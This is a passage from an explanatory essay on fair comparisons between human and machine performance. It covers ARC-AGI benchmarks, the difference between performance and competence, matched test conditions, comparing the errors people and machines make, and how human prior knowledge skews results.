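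*H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on an earlier version of the test, makes the same point about pay, time pressure and the choice of participants. It describes its averages as the typical performance of a worker on Amazon's crowd-work site at a given rate of pay. It distinguishes this from human competence, meaning whether any person could solve the problem in principle, which should be a more lasting standard. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game is about competence, while OpenAI's 48% is about performance.

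More recent guidance also covers test conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws its recommendations from cognitive science, where researchers have long debated how to design such comparisons. It cites evidence that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities, and that people and models need carefully matched conditions. It also warns that asking a language model a question isn't the same as measuring the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. A model may answer poorly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet still assign the grammatical one a higher probability.

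*Can you hear me now?* (2020) contrasts studies that use average human accuracy to decide whether a machine has reached "human level" with studies that test whether people and machines make the same errors. Comparing errors is more useful for an equal-input test. If doctors and the program misdiagnose the same patients from the same blood results, those results are probably ambiguous, but if they misdiagnose different patients, each may be missing something that the other can use.

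### What people bring with them

The main objection to the equal-input test is that a person never has only the machine's input. A doctor reading a page of blood results also remembers medical school, years of patients and the flu that is going round. If the doctor interprets the results better than the program, the cause may be that knowledge rather than better reasoning.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge can matter. They built a simple game with familiar objects such as ladders and keys, then made versions that disguised them. The underlying game was the same, but players could no longer guess from an object's appearance whether to climb or avoid it. Removing some of these visual cues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. A learning program that starts with no prior knowledge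 cannot use these cues, so comparing it with people on the ordinary version exaggerates how much better people are at learning.

ARC Prize tries to avoid this by using only "core knowledge" in its games, meaning basic ideas such as objects and their movement, with no words or cultural symbols. People then gain no advantage from knowing what a key is for, but they still benefit from eyesight, because they see a coloured picture while the model receives it as text. The picture and the text contain the same information, so an ideal player would do equally well with either. A real person given 4,096 numbers per move would probably do terribly, but that would be weak evidence that the numbers were insufficient.

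Models also bring background knowledge from training on far more text than anyone could read, so humans don't always have the advantage. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) warn in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret a machine's results. Researchers may think a task needs no special knowledge only because they all have that knowledge already.

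A person's failure is more informative when the person has relevant knowledge that the machine lacks. If experienced doctors can't make a diagnosis from the blood results, the developer has good reason to collect more data. If they can, the developer still has to find out what knowledge they used. One way is to repeat the test with medical students, and then with students who have read a short summary of what the doctors know. If the summary closes most of the gap between students and doctors, the developer should try giving it to the program before redesigning its reasoning.
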